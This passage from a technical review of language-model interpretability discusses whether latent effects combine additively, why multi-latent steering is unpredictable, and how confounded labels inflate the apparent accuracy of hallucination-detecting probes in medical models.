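in which each latent has a fixed effect θᵢ. Their measure, SAR₁, is the share of the variance in g(S) that the best additive model leaves unexplained. It is 0 if effects simply add up. For the model that refuses only when two latents are both active, it is 1/3, and for an output that is the exclusive-or of two latents, it is 1.

SAR₁ measures how the effects of latents on the model's output combine, whereas synergy is the information about an attribute that is available only from the latents jointly. In the noise-cancelling example, the two features have synergy about the attribute, but their effects in a model that outputs X1 − X2 are perfectly additive.

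At the main layers tested in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the median SAR₁ for six behaviours was between 0.015 and 0.082. For gendered pronouns it was 0.035, 0.049 and 0.082 in the three models. Adding up these latents' single effects is therefore a good approximation, at least when one removes contributions that are already present. The approximation is worse in earlier layers, with an SAR₁ of 0.32 for number comparisons at layer 8 of Llama.

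Using latents as the units is part of the reason. Ma and colleagues rewrote the same 16 contributions in randomly rotated coordinates and repeated the measurement. Latents had a lower SAR₁ than the rotated coordinates in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For pronouns in Mistral, the median over 100 prompts was 0.024 for latents and 0.141 for rotated coordinates.

Steering with several latents was much less predictable. The researchers took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Adding a term for every pair of directions lowered this to 39%. These figures include some error from fitting the models to a limited number of combinations. Still, such interventions plausibly interact strongly, because a change at one layer alters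 the input to all later ones. Steering with several latents therefore requires testing the combination itself.

### When information is the right target

Information can still be used to choose features for a monitor. A monitor has to predict whether an answer is hallucinated, and a feature can do that without causing the hallucination. For example, if a latent fires only after a model has selected an invented figure, ablating it might not change the answer, but it could still be an excellent predictor of hallucination. Choosing latents by their effect on the output could exclude this one and make the monitor worse.

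The medical probes are useful for choosing which answers to review. At a threshold that catches 80% of Llama-3.1's hallucinations, 47% of the flagged answers are hallucinated, compared with 21% of all answers. A reviewer who checks only flagged answers would find more than twice as many hallucinations per answer read as one who checks answers at random.

Information is also the right measure of what someone could learn from a representation. If a company shares its stored image vectors, a recipient can train a new classifier to predict gender from them, whether or not the original model used gender.

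Guo and colleagues still consider observational scores useful for finding candidates for intervention. One can use information scores to shorten the list of latents, attribution to predict their effects, and a real intervention to check the predictions. The first step can drop a latent that has a large effect on the output but little relation to the labels, so computing attributions for all latents is safer where possible.

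### Confounded labels

A monitor depends on what the labels measure, and a feature that only correlates with the attribute, such as one for the topic or the wording, can also score well. In the medical study, for example, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 2% to 75% across datasets and models, so identifying the dataset already helps predict hallucination.

The published counts are enough to calculate the AUROC of a detector that uses only the question's source dataset. The table compares it with the AUROCs of the actual probes on all datasets combined and of probes trained and tested on MedQA, the largest dataset.

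| Model | Probe, all datasets | Dataset identity only | Probe, MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.719 | 0.661 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.770 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.667 | 0.785 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probe predicts hallucination barely better than the dataset alone does, and within MedQA it is not far above chance. Much of the apparent hallucination signal in these two models could therefore reflect the type of question. In Llama-3.1, the signal is also clear within MedQA.

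Confounding may also partly explain the failure to control hallucination. Steering neurons that distinguish exam questions from questions about research papers would probably not make answers more accurate. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because steering did not work reliably in Llama-3.1 either.

The usual remedy is to condition on the confounder C, such as the dataset or topic, and rank features by I(X;A|C), the mutual information between feature X and attribute A within each group, averaged across groups.

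Suppose half of all questions are on a hard topic, where 70% of answers are hallucinated, and half are on an easy one, where 10% are. A latent that fires on exactly the hard questions carries 0.296 bits about hallucination, slightly more than F3 carries about its attribute. The latent is constant within each topic, so its score conditional on topic is 0. A permutation test should likewise shuffle labels only within each topic, so that the topic's effect alone does not pass the threshold as a discovery.

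Conditioning on topic can make results worse. If the mix of topics in use will match the data, topic is a legitimate warning sign, and ignoring it makes a monitor less accurate. If every harmful request in the data is about weapons and every harmless one is about something else, harmfulness doesn't vary within either group, so all conditional scores are zero. Only new examples can then separate harm from weapons. Estimation error also grows with the number of groups, as it does when conditioning on more features.

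Conditioning on a consequence of the attribute can create a relation between the attribute and an unrelated feature. Suppose invented answers and answers on technical topics both tend to be longer, but whether an answer is invented is unrelated to whether its topic is technical. Among answers of the same length, a non-technical one is then more likely to be invented, because its topic doesn't explain its length. A latent for technical topics would therefore receive a positive score. The noise-cancelling pair is an exact example of this effect.

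A feature can remain informative after known confounders are controlled for, even if the model does not use it. Guo and colleagues fitted their probes separately for each combination of task, answer and prompt length. Otherwise, differences between these groups would have accounted for 63% to 82% of a typical probe's slope, depending on the model. The poor predictions in their results came from probes fitted this way.
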